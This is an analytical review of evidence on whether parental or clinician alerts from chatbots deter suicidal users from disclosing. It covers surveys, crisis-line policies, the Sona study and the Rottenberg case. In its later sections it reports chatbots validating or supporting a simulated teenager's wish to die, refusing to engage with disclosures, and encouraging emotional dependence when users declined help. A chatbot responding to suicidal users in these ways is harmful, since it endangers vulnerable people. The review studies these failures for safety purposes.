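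Suppose that 100 teenagers would tell a chatbot about serious suicidal thoughts if it alerted nobody, and that the parents of 50 of them don't know. Without alerts, none of those parents would find out from the chatbot. Now suppose that alerts led a third of the teenagers to stay silent, whether or not their parents knew, and that every remaining disclosure led to an alert. The parents of about 33 teenagers would then learn of the danger, but another 33 teenagers would lose whatever help the chatbot's replies would have given them. Many people would accept that tradeoff, as long as the parents responded well.

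### What parents do once they know

The best evidence on how parents respond comes from users of MMGuardian, a paid app that parents install on a child's phone. It scans text messages, web browsing and social media for signs of suicide risk and alerts the parent. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 parents who had received such an alert, 87% of them within two days of receiving it. The children were 14 years old on average. 32% of the parents first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm.

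Most parents felt nervous or sad, and many blamed themselves. Their most common responses were to tell the child they loved them, ask questions and take the child's feelings seriously. Burke and colleagues give figures for several other responses.

| What parents did after the alert | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
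| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Took steps such as locking away dangerous items | About a third |
| Limited the child's use of a phone or device | Nearly a third |
| Limited time with friends | Just under 10% |

Punishing the child, avoiding the subject and calling emergency services were among the least common responses. But a teenager who loses her phone after an alert may well see that as punishment, even if her parents don't call it that.

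Of the parents, 62% thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child overall, and 35% saw no change. About a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. Trust probably matters more for later disclosure than the overall relationship does, because a teenager can feel closer to her mother after a good conversation and still decide to be more careful about what she types.

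These results probably make alerts look better than they are. Burke and colleagues surveyed only parents, mostly within days of an alert, when a teenager might not yet have worked out how her parents knew. Parents who shouted or did nothing were less likely to volunteer for a survey about their child's mental health. More than half of the parents who took part had been suicidal themselves at some time, which may have made them more understanding than most. The study also left out parents who were not concerned by the alert, including 73 of the 290 who had completed most of the survey, so it can't show how often alerts are false alarms or how false alarms affect families. On average, parents remembered receiving about 15 alerts since they had subscribed.

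*Parents of Adolescents Who Experience Suicidal Phenomena*, a research review, describes a wider range of reactions. In several studies, punishment, conflict or silence about the suicidal thoughts damaged the relationship between parent and child. Some parents did not realise how serious the danger was. Relationships improved when parents talked more with their child, took the child's feelings seriously and were willing to compromise.

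Closer supervision may also protect teenagers. Burke and colleagues cite a study of over 6,000 young people in which more parental monitoring predicted less self-harm later. However, teenagers who get on well with their parents may both tell them more and harm themselves less, so the monitoring itself may not explain the difference. Nobody appears to have tested whether teenagers whose parents receive alerts attempt suicide less often.

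### A comparison with contraception

Research on sexual health care suggests how strongly teenagers can object to a rule that involves their parents. In spring 1999, Reddy and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin, asking what they would do if the clinics had to tell parents that a girl was seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases.

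The ACLU's *Preventing Teenagers from Getting Contraceptives Unless They Tell a Parent*, a page by a civil liberties organisation that opposes such rules, divides the 59% into 47% who would stop using all the services and 12% who would stop using some or would delay. Reddy and colleagues also found that 11% would stop or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, even though the survey stated that parents would be told only about contraceptives. If teenagers reacted to chatbot alerts in the same way, some would also stop mentioning problems that would not trigger an alert, such as loneliness or bullying.

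In a later survey, most girls under 18 at 79 clinics across the United States in 2003–2004 came with their parents' knowledge, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health. If the law required the clinic to notify their parents, 59% said they would still go there for prescribed contraceptives. The Wisconsin figure was also 59%, but it measured nearly the opposite. About 41% of the girls in the later survey did not say they would still go, which is not far from the 47% in Wisconsin who would have stopped using all services.

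Parental involvement is easier to defend for suicide risk than for contraception. Parents may be able to keep a suicidal teenager alive, but a girl can use contraceptives safely without her parents' knowledge, and the main thing they could do on finding out is object. The girls also expected their parents to oppose their use of contraceptives, while a suicidal teenager may partly want her parents to know. And OpenAI reserves its alerts for serious concerns, but a notification law would have covered every girl who asked for contraceptives.

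In another respect, the comparison may understate the effect of alerts, because a girl who avoided the clinics had to give up their services or find them elsewhere, while a teenager can keep using ChatGPT for everything else and not mention suicide. But both clinic surveys asked about intentions, and some girls who said they would stay away might have gone when they needed to.

In the Guttmacher Institute's account, the strongest predictor of continuing to attend was having parents who already knew about the visits. If the same is true of suicidal thoughts, alerts will silence few teenagers whose parents already know and many whose parents don't, so the most disclosures would be lost in families where an alert would be the parents' first warning. In the example of 100 teenagers, if the third who fell silent all came from the 50 families where the parents did not know, only about 17 parents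 would learn something new, half as many as before.

The teenagers who stay away may also be at higher risk. In a national survey that NEJM Clinician summarises, boys who had avoided health care because they worried about confidentiality were more likely than other boys to have symptoms of depression, to have suicidal thoughts and to have attempted suicide.

No published study appears to have measured what teenagers tell a chatbot before and after a company announces parental alerts. The closest evidence comes from the prevention trial whose consent form began, partway through, to warn adolescents that confidentiality could be broken. Fox and colleagues say the people told might be parents, guardians or other professionals. They give the fall in reports of suicidal thoughts as 7%, but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points.

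### Parents want more alerts than experts do

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology responded to excerpts from real conversations between young people and characters on Character.AI. Parents tended to see a high risk as soon as suicide came up. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the character. The experts wanted the service to contact other people only in a crisis, and to protect young users in other ways the rest of the time. Parents also wanted notifications about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, with advice on how to raise the subject.

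Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which excessive surveillance damaged trust between parents and teenagers. In one study they cite, 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave the lowest rating. Children who are angry with an app are more likely to review it, but the reviews' complaints about family relationships fit what a quarter of the MMGuardian parents noticed.

The experts' approach of looking for patterns avoids alerting a parent to every dark joke, but it could miss a teenager's first explicit mention of suicide. Common Sense Media suspected that this was why its new ChatGPT accounts triggered no alerts. A rule could avoid this problem by treating even a single explicit statement of suicidal thoughts as a crisis and looking for patterns only in vaguer remarks.

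Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, found similar demand for alerts. They showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 invented chatbot exchanges, most of which seemed harmless at first sight, such as a child asking whether to climb on the roof to see the stars. Most parents wanted a text message or other immediate notification when a child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. Because a six-year-old on a roof needs a parent at once, some of this demand is weak evidence of what parents of a 16-year-old should receive.

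Meta's policy is to alert parents in cases of doubt and list the topics a teenager has raised, which is closer to what these parents wanted. OpenAI's stated threshold is closer to what the experts preferred. Neither study included interviews with teenagers about the alerts, and parents who ask for more alerts may not have considered that teenagers who expect to be reported for ordinary worries will say less about serious ones.

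### When home is not safe

An alert could make matters worse for some teenagers, including those in sexual and gender minorities. A parent who asks why a child is suicidal may discover the child's sexuality or gender identity, which the child may have good reason to hide. Teenagers in these minorities are also more likely to trigger an alert. The 2021 paper by Burke and colleagues cites research in which these teenagers were at least two to three times as likely as their peers to have suicidal thoughts.

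In the survey, gender minority teenagers were more likely than heterosexual, cisgender teenagers to say they had held back because a therapist might tell their parents. Both sexual and gender minority teenagers were more likely to have feared worrying their parents. But the groups did not clearly differ in how often they had told their parents about suicidal thoughts, or in how honest they had been with professionals. Only 117 of the 931 teenagers were heterosexual and cisgender, which makes small differences hard to detect. The survey asked about worrying parents but not about rejection or violence, so it can't show how many of these teenagers had hostile parents.

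Parents had the lowest and most varied ratings of all the listeners in Rodriguez's survey of adults. Even if the alert includes no transcript, a parent who learns of a worrying conversation can demand to see it on the teenager's phone.

An alert is even more dangerous when a young person is being abused, because the parent who receives it may be the abuser. *How many times did I not want to live a life* is based on interviews with 21 people aged 15 to 25 in Canada and Ireland who had been sexually abused when they were young and had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It cites earlier findings that survivors do worse when the people they tell don't support them. Those findings are about disclosing abuse, not about suicide alerts, but they give reason to fear the effects of alerting a parent who is abusive or doesn't believe the child.

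Nobody seems to have counted how often alerts reach abusive parents. The MMGuardian survey couldn't measure this, because such parents are unlikely to volunteer for it or to describe what happened honestly. A company's reviewers would also have trouble identifying them, since they may have only the flagged conversation, and a teenager who is afraid of her father may not have mentioned him in it. If she knows he would receive the alert, hiding her suicidal thoughts from the chatbot may be the safer choice at home, even though it leaves her without help.

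## Do people still disclose when a service says staff will contact them?

Some people disclose suicidal thoughts even after a service has told them that staff will respond. In a study of Sona, a mental wellbeing chatbot, adults learned beforehand that someone from the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. About one in eight people in one group and one in five in another reported suicidal thoughts anyway (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*). The study comes closer than any other to the situation of a chatbot user who knows about escalation. But every participant received the notice, so it can't show how many more would have disclosed without it.

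### Two ways to trigger an alert

The participants came from Prolific and CloudResearch, two websites that recruit people for online research. The first group joined in April 2026. The second joined in July and included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because Glasner and colleagues wanted enough disclosures in conversation to test their detection system. The higher rate of suicidal thoughts in July therefore isn't evidence that people had become more willing to disclose them.

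Before asking about suicide, the app told participants that if they reported worrying symptoms, a member of the clinical team would phone them, or try to reach them in other ways, to offer support. A clinician who thought a participant was in acute danger could also call the emergency contact the participant had named when enrolling, or ask local services to check on the participant. As the paper describes it, the notice mentioned only support from the team, which people may find less threatening than a warning about relatives or police.

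The last question on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Participants who gave any answer other than "not at all" triggered an alert to the clinicians and saw a message that somebody would be in touch, along with details of crisis services.

From July, what participants told Sona could also trigger an alert. After each conversation, a classifier based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 checked the whole transcript for suicidal ideation, self-harm or imminent harm to others. A clinician assessed the risk after every alert, however it was triggered.

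| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| Reported suicidal thoughts on it | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| People with at least one alert | 81 | 172, over 30 days |
| Alerts from conversations | Not monitored | 50 |
| Average time until staff first tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Alerted people whom staff reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |

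A user might find the service slower than the average delay suggests. Glasner and colleagues could calculate the delay for only 91 of July's 284 alerts. Eight of the 50 conversational alerts came on a weekend, outside the team's working hours.

### How many people may have stayed silent?

The 13% in April is compatible with no concealment or with a great deal. If the notice reduced reports by 36%, as the prospect of a referral did among the National Guard soldiers, about 20% of the group would have reported suicidal thoughts without it, which is not implausible. Glasner and colleagues note that their figures are broadly similar to the 9–15% found in outpatient mental health clinics. But patients in those clinics also know that staff may act on their answers, so the similarity doesn't show that the notice had no effect.

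In April, about a fifth of the people who had installed the app and agreed to take part (160 of 784) never completed the questionnaire. The notice may have put some of them off, but it was probably not the main reason, because only 22 of 672 dropped out at that stage in July under much the same procedure.

Far fewer people brought up suicidal thoughts in conversation than reported them when asked. Conversations produced only 50 alerts, so at least 122 of the 172 people with an alert in July triggered one only through the questionnaire. Missed disclosures don't seem to explain the difference. Clinicians reviewed the available conversations of people who had reported suicidal thoughts and found no further case of active suicidal ideation that needed an alert. Some participants may have felt that they had already told the service, or may have wanted to talk about something else. Others may have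 been willing to tick a box but not to start a conversation about it. Users of general chatbots mostly aren't asked about suicidal thoughts, so a smaller share of those who have them may disclose them than did through Sona's questionnaire.

Glasner and colleagues suggest that the notice may have led some people to underreport. They were evaluating Sona's safety procedures, and their listed affiliations include a company, Digital Therapeutics, Inc., as well as the University of California, Los Angeles. It would be valuable for researchers with no commercial interest to replicate the study, preferably with people who had sought out a chatbot while in distress rather than volunteers from a research website.

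### Some people took it back on the phone

Clinicians who reached participants gave them a short screening interview about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. In April, 22 people completed it, and 15 of them answered no to every question, although all had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire. In July, every answer was no in 30 of 71 interviews (42%).

Some of these people weren't contradicting themselves, since the questionnaire item also covers thoughts of self-harm. But the pattern resembles the earlier study, in which many people denied by telephone what they had just reported in an app. Some of Sona's participants may have disclosed suicidal thoughts on a form, then denied them to a person who could act on the disclosure. If so, people can withdraw disclosures after an alert as well as withhold them beforehand, and a count of alerts won't show this.

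Of the 75 people in the two groups who completed the interview, only one said they were having thoughts of killing themselves at that moment. This participant had reported suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire and had not responded to calls, emails or texts. A month later they reported suicidal thoughts again. This time they ignored calls but answered texts, and told the clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. They refused a fuller assessment and a safety plan. The clinician tried the emergency contact without success, then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited the participant, who denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital. The danger may have passed by then, or the participant may have been willing to tell a clinician by text what they would not tell a police officer in person.

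The low number of acute cases is weak evidence that few people were at acute risk, because staff could assess only those who responded. Most of the people they reached already had some mental health care (18 of 25 in April and 44 of 73 in July). People without care may have had different reasons for answering or avoiding a call.

### Many did not believe the notice

Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people from the July group about being contacted. Several were surprised, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might get in touch. One had expected an automated message at most and said, "I didn't think you guys would actually do it." Another had assumed the software would just give out a phone number.

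These answers make the disclosure rates harder to interpret, because people who don't believe a notice have little reason to hide anything. If chatbot companies start contacting people reliably, and users hear about it from friends, the same notice could discourage more disclosures than it did in this study.

The seven interviewees mostly welcomed the contact. One felt that people were concerned about them, and another respected the app more because a human was monitoring what users said to it. None of the published comments describes someone using Sona less or becoming more guarded afterwards. But all seven had triggered an alert and agreed to an hour-long interview about it for a $50 gift card, and someone who resented the call would probably have declined. One interviewee disliked giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly, and several wanted a more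 explicit warning, such as a separate page at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service.

### Were people avoiding the calls?

Staff never reached 56 of the 81 people with an alert in April or 99 of the 172 in July. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown share of those not reached may have been avoiding contact. Others may have been at work or may never answer calls from numbers they don't recognise.

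The team introduced text messages in July. Of the July group's 98 successful contacts, 28 were by text and 58 by phone. Some people who avoid phone calls will apparently answer a text. The share of people reached rose from 31% to 42.4%, though that group also had more symptoms, and staff had more chances to reach people with several alerts.

Many of those who didn't respond kept using the chatbot. In April, 48 of the 56 (86%) had at least one more conversation with Sona, and 17 (30%) were still active a month or more after the alert. In July, 55 of the 99 (56%) came back at least once. So people who didn't answer a call were often still willing to use the service, though they may have been avoiding human contact. The paper doesn't report whether they mentioned suicide again, or give comparable figures for people staff did reach.

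### Crisis lines that send help without consent, and some that don't

Unlike many callers to crisis lines, Sona's participants had not contacted the service in a crisis. Crisis lines have long disagreed about whether to send police or an ambulance to someone who doesn't want them.

In the United States, people can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 crisis centres whose rules appear in 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Samaritans runs a volunteer helpline in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Trans Lifeline, an American line whose operators are all trans, explains its policy in *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*

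| Service | When it may act without consent | How callers can learn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline | Imminent risk of suicide or an attempt in progress, after less invasive options have failed | Public web pages and terms of service |
| Samaritans | When a caller seems incapable of rational decisions, and in several other cases, such as risk of harm to an identifiable child | A list of exceptions on its website |
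| Trans Lifeline | A credible threat to another person, or a legal duty to report child abuse | Its website, and operators who reassure callers |

The hotline Samaritans NYC promises not to send police or an ambulance, or take any other action, without a caller's consent. It doesn't use caller ID or trace calls. Volunteers at the British and Irish line can't see a caller's number either, although its system can restrict numbers that call very often. Counsellors at 988 can't see a caller's exact location, but CBS News reports that in rare cases they can ask an emergency dispatcher to try to locate the call.

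The 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines risk as imminent if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future" without urgent action. Counsellors must first try to agree on a plan with the caller. A supervisor reviews every case in which emergency services went out and checks whether the counsellor sought consent. The policy does not require counsellors to explain any of this at the start of a call.

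There are serious arguments for the rule. 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges the effects of involuntary hospitalisation and doubts about police responses, but argues that people who call a suicide prevention service are usually ambivalent about dying. Failing to send help may also lead to deaths. Researchers who monitored calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 found that counsellors sent emergency services in only six of 33 suicide attempts in progress, and took no steps towards a rescue in ten. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024), who works for the organisation that runs 988, says this research is why the network developed its guidelines.

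### A reassuring figure with a catch

988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers texters and chatters*, a page for the public, states that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. Drapeau's data largely support the first figure but support the second only with a qualification.

Staff at the centres that reported data on imminent risk from late 2019 to 2023 sent emergency services on 38,759 of nearly two million calls, or 2.0%. The person had agreed to 43% of these dispatches and had not agreed to 42%. In the remaining 14%, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether they had agreed. At the national back-up centres, which Drapeau lists separately, the person had agreed to 52% of dispatches. For the first group of centres, it is true that "over half" agreed only if the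 people nobody found are left out.

The 2% figure also covers all callers, many of whom are in no immediate danger. Drapeau found that dispatches without consent equalled about a quarter of the calls involving imminent risk. This is approximate because the centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, but a 2012 study of 491 imminent-risk calls also found that counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of them. A suicidal person who relies on the 2% figure could badly underestimate the chance of an unwanted visit, and feel deceived if one followed.

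Callers also can't tell how strictly a particular centre applies the rule. In a 2007 sample of four centres, 0.5% to 8.5% of calls led to a dispatch, depending on the centre. Drapeau concedes that the definition of imminent risk may be too vague and that two counsellors could judge the same caller differently.

### Do callers hold back or hang up?

Many Americans worry about what might happen if they contact 988. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most US Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023), 41% were concerned that contacting it would bring the police and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. Ipsos' *Americans overwhelmingly support 988 Lifeline funding* (2026) reports that 52% were concerned about police in June 2026, and that the figure was 69% among LGBTQ+ adults.

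But worried people may still call. In the same 2026 poll, 11% of LGBTQ+ adults had contacted 988 in a crisis of their own, compared with 5% of other adults. A group's stated concern is therefore a poor guide to whether its members make contact. Fear may still deter some LGBTQ+ adults, since their higher rate of contact may reflect greater need.

People also don't necessarily object to someone coming in person. In *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) asked 250 Californians what would matter in deciding whether to contact 988. Of these, 71% said it was very important to know that mental health professionals would go to the scene if the risk was imminent. Some respondents may have been thinking of a relative in crisis rather than themselves. Still, the result suggests a notice could be less off-putting if it named a mental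 health team instead of the police. Aubel and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed study of why people are more or less willing to contact 988.

There is even less evidence about what callers hide during a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes* followed up 801 callers to American crisis lines in 2003–2004 whom staff had recorded as not suicidal. Nearly 12% later reported having had suicidal thoughts during or since the call. Some had probably concealed them, but others may not have been asked, or may have had the thoughts only after the call.

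Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, quotes hotline users who kept suicidal thoughts to themselves for fear of another forced rescue. One didn't know what might lead staff to call the police, because the hotline had not explained how it decided. The website also describes a caller who hung up in fright when a counsellor proposed sending police, but police and an ambulance still arrived 15 minutes later. These accounts show that some people hold back or hang up, but not how often, and readers with bad experiences are more likely to send in their stories.

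Trans Lifeline believes its own rule has the opposite effect. It says callers often ask whether the operator will call someone if they say how they feel, and many share more difficult thoughts once reassured. It has not published figures to support this. In its 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of these said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. But the survey predates 988, and respondents may have feared mistreatment by an operator as well as a visit from police. Even if callers to Trans Lifeline disclosed more than callers to 988, the rule might not be the reason, since they would also be talking to another trans person and would have chosen a service they trusted.

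For many suicidal people, fear of intervention may not be the main obstacle. The trial protocol *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* includes a 2021 pilot study in which visitors to a Dutch helpline's online self-test explained in their own words why they were unlikely to contact a counsellor. In the 1,083 usable answers from people with severe suicidal thoughts, the most common reason was that talking wouldn't help (259 mentions), and a promise never to send the police would do little to change that view.

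## What do people do instead of disclosing openly, and can a chatbot still notice?

People who fear what will happen if they tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may leave the thoughts out, understate them, hint at them, or switch to another service or account. Some of these choices leave a better chance of getting help than others.

People who say nothing about their suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to notice. A company could look for signs of distress in everything else they type, but this would probably work badly. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 real conversations donated by 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT about mental health more often (5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1%) and used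 it more at night. But the best model for identifying them from language alone was only slightly better than chance. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, it would pick the right one 59% of the time. About a third of the people it flagged had the symptoms, and it missed just over half of the people who had them. The model used simple word categories, so a more sophisticated one might do better. But the questionnaire left out suicidal thoughts, which are rarer than depression and probably harder to infer.

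People who understate their thoughts may still get a sympathetic reply and a helpline number. But if someone describes a plan as a passing thought, reviewers who alert relatives only about serious concerns have little reason to act. Understatement can also mislead relatives who do find out, because they think they know how bad things are.

Someone who hints at suicidal thoughts has a better chance of getting help than someone who says nothing, as long as the listener picks up the hint. A friend may notice that she doesn't sound like herself, while a chatbot may answer only the literal question.

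Moving elsewhere can help or harm people, depending on where they go. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, notes that people can still use an account with no trusted contact. They might disclose just as much there, but nobody they know would be alerted. Someone who stops confiding in a chatbot and instead calls a helpline they trust may be better off.

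### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in "Harry", a therapist persona she created by giving ChatGPT instructions she found on Reddit. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Around early November 2024, Rottenberg told Harry that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving. She also wrote that she was seeing a therapist but not being truthful with her, and that she didn't intend to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts.

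Rottenberg's parents knew for the last seven weeks of her life that she was considering suicide, although Scripps News reported that nobody did. Hepburn's *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log* reports that Rottenberg phoned them in crisis on 14 December. They drove to fetch her, and she persuaded them that it had been a passing thought. She kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, played down the danger with her parents and was explicit with ChatGPT.

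Reiley argues in her essay that the chatbot helped her daughter, Rottenberg, build a "black box" that made it harder for others to see how severe her distress was. She told NPR that without the chatbot there would probably have been more "spillover" into her daughter's relationships with real people. *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (The Times, 2025) gives the most concrete example. After the December crisis, Rottenberg's parents asked her to list things she would do for herself each day. She returned with a thoughtful list, which they took as a sign that she was thinking clearly. They learned only after her death that ChatGPT had written it.

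Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who hid her own suicidal thoughts decades ago, replied in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) that it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for Rottenberg's secrecy. She points out that people confided such secrets to diaries and unsent letters long before AI. She also cites research in which two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before. The original review gave half, but Freedenthal's figure takes account of the size of each study. She predicts, without giving data, that "far fewer" suicidal users will confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying people. One reader commented that he would switch to another AI system. Freedenthal wrote this a month before OpenAI launched its parental alerts.

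The two arguments are compatible, because people can hide suicidal thoughts without a chatbot, but a chatbot could still make hiding easier, for instance by giving someone enough relief to seem fine to others. Reiley makes this point to Hepburn when she calls the chatbot a "release valve". But relief might also help a person get through a bad night, and nobody knows which effect was stronger for Rottenberg. Reiley told Scripps News that we can't know whether her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she hadn't had ChatGPT. She told The Times that she does not blame AI for the death.

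The case is even weaker evidence of what Rottenberg would have done had she expected an alert. ChatGPT could not alert anyone at the time, and the instructions she chose asked it to keep what she said private. If she had expected an alert, she might have told ChatGPT less, gone elsewhere or talked to her parents sooner. Her behaviour doesn't show which was most likely, because she first wrote that she would tell nobody and then told her parents. Her reasons for hiding are also uncertain. Reiley's essay suggests that Rottenberg may have feared involuntary commitment, while a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR saw shame in them.

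An alert in November could have reached her parents about five weeks before they learned of the danger, but it might not have been enough to save her either. Even if Trusted Contact had existed and she had named one of them, that parent would have learned only that suicide had come up in a worrying way, not that she had set a time. She could then have reassured her parents, as she did in December.

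### Explicit statements and hints

ChatGPT recognised what Rottenberg told it. Scripps News reports that the persona's instructions barred referrals to professionals and that ChatGPT appears to have complied. But the exchanges published by The New York Times and NPR show it recommending professional help and the 988 crisis line, though its advice never led anyone else to act.

Chatbots are less reliable when the user is less direct. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues reviewed studies of general-purpose and companion chatbots and found that they perform best when the risk is obviously high or low, and worse when it is intermediate or ambiguous. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect signs of suicide risk at least 20% of the time. In another, 30% of chatbots supported a fictional teenage girl's wish to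 die, apparently because she had expressed it as a euphemism. Newer chatbots are much better at responding to explicit statements from simulated teenagers, but still struggle when warning signs are spread over several messages.

The review also reports that companion chatbots tend to do worse than general-purpose ones when adolescents are in crisis. A teenager who leaves ChatGPT for a companion service to avoid an alert may therefore be talking to one that is less likely to notice a hint or refer her to help.

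Adolescents often hint at suicidal thoughts and reveal them gradually whether or not they fear an alert, so a hint is not evidence that a user is trying to avoid one. They may be unsure what they feel, or want to see how the listener reacts. Zuromski and colleagues say it is not yet known whether young people test chatbots with milder statements before telling them more.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on a larger scale, in 32,555 conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager. When asked about something she had not yet shared, the teenager disclosed it plainly in some versions, and in others gave only some details, hinted or denied it. An instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety reduced failures across all the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots still failed to respond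 properly to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time. Telling a chatbot that a user is a teenager therefore doesn't seem to be enough to help it respond to hints.

A chatbot could fail by missing a hint or by noticing the risk and responding badly, so the 52% does not measure the share of hints that chatbots overlook. The standards were also demanding, since the failure rate for responding to self-harm was close to 75%.

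Some current chatbots can notice risk early. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes four conversations in which a simulated teenage girl opened with the same hesitant message. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 checked on her safety in their first reply. The conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 raised concerns later, and Grok gave her crisis lines while validating her suicidal thoughts. Four conversations are too few to show how common early recognition is.

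Even a chatbot that has identified a user as suicidal may not respond well. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Risky replies came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, but also from refusals to engage. When told that a message expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies did not reliably become safer.

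These studies mostly examine a chatbot's replies, whereas a separate classifier may decide whether a conversation goes to human review. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time, but this doesn't show how often such cues lead to an alert. Zuromski and colleagues found virtually no research on real-time detection in the chatbots people use, and no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots. They work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message, so they may be inclined to see a need for human help. However, others have also found that chatbots struggle with hints.

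### What happens after a user turns down help

Users can also become less open after an explicit disclosure by refusing help or changing the subject. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) simulated this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user opened with a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intent to act. She declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then talked about medieval history.

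In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in each case.

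A chatbot that stops recommending help may still check on the user's safety. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while she was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash was persistent in recommending help, but after she changed the subject, it asked about her safety in only 0.7% of its replies. However, chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Mock and colleagues similarly found that more than 90% of chatbots encouraged emotional dependence more when the simulated teenager declined outside help.

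Chatbots sustained an average of 1.26 more refusals when the user had disclosed an intent to act than when she had expressed only a passive wish to be dead. The odds that they would recommend help again after she changed the subject were also about ten times as high. Someone who plays down an intent to act may therefore also get less follow-up from the chatbot.

It isn't clear how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeated referrals can put people off, and a refusal doesn't always mean the danger is growing. In a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the chatbot, which the researchers regard as a sign that the immediate crisis had eased.

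Asking why a user doesn't want help might work better than repeating the advice to seek it. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the simulated user to seek help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping her. A real user who refused because she thought a helpline would send the police might say so when asked, and the chatbot could then explain the helpline's actual policy. Nepal and colleagues didn't test whether this works. Their simulated user had no history and no reasons of her own, and consumer apps may have safeguards that the tested models lacked.

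### If a notice makes people less explicit

Suicidal thoughts are hardest to detect when people only hint at them. If a notice about alerts leads people to hint at thoughts they would otherwise have stated outright, it makes those thoughts harder to detect. This is an untested inference from the studies of detection and the evidence that people hold back when they fear consequences.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 users would state suicidal thoughts outright, and that a service recognises 95% of explicit statements but only half of hints. It would miss 5 people. If a notice about alerts led 40 of the users to hint instead, the service would miss 3 of the 60 who were still explicit and 20 of the 40 who hinted, or 23 in total. If those 40 said nothing at all, it would miss 43. A notice could therefore do harm without silencing anyone, and better detection of hints would reduce that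 harm.

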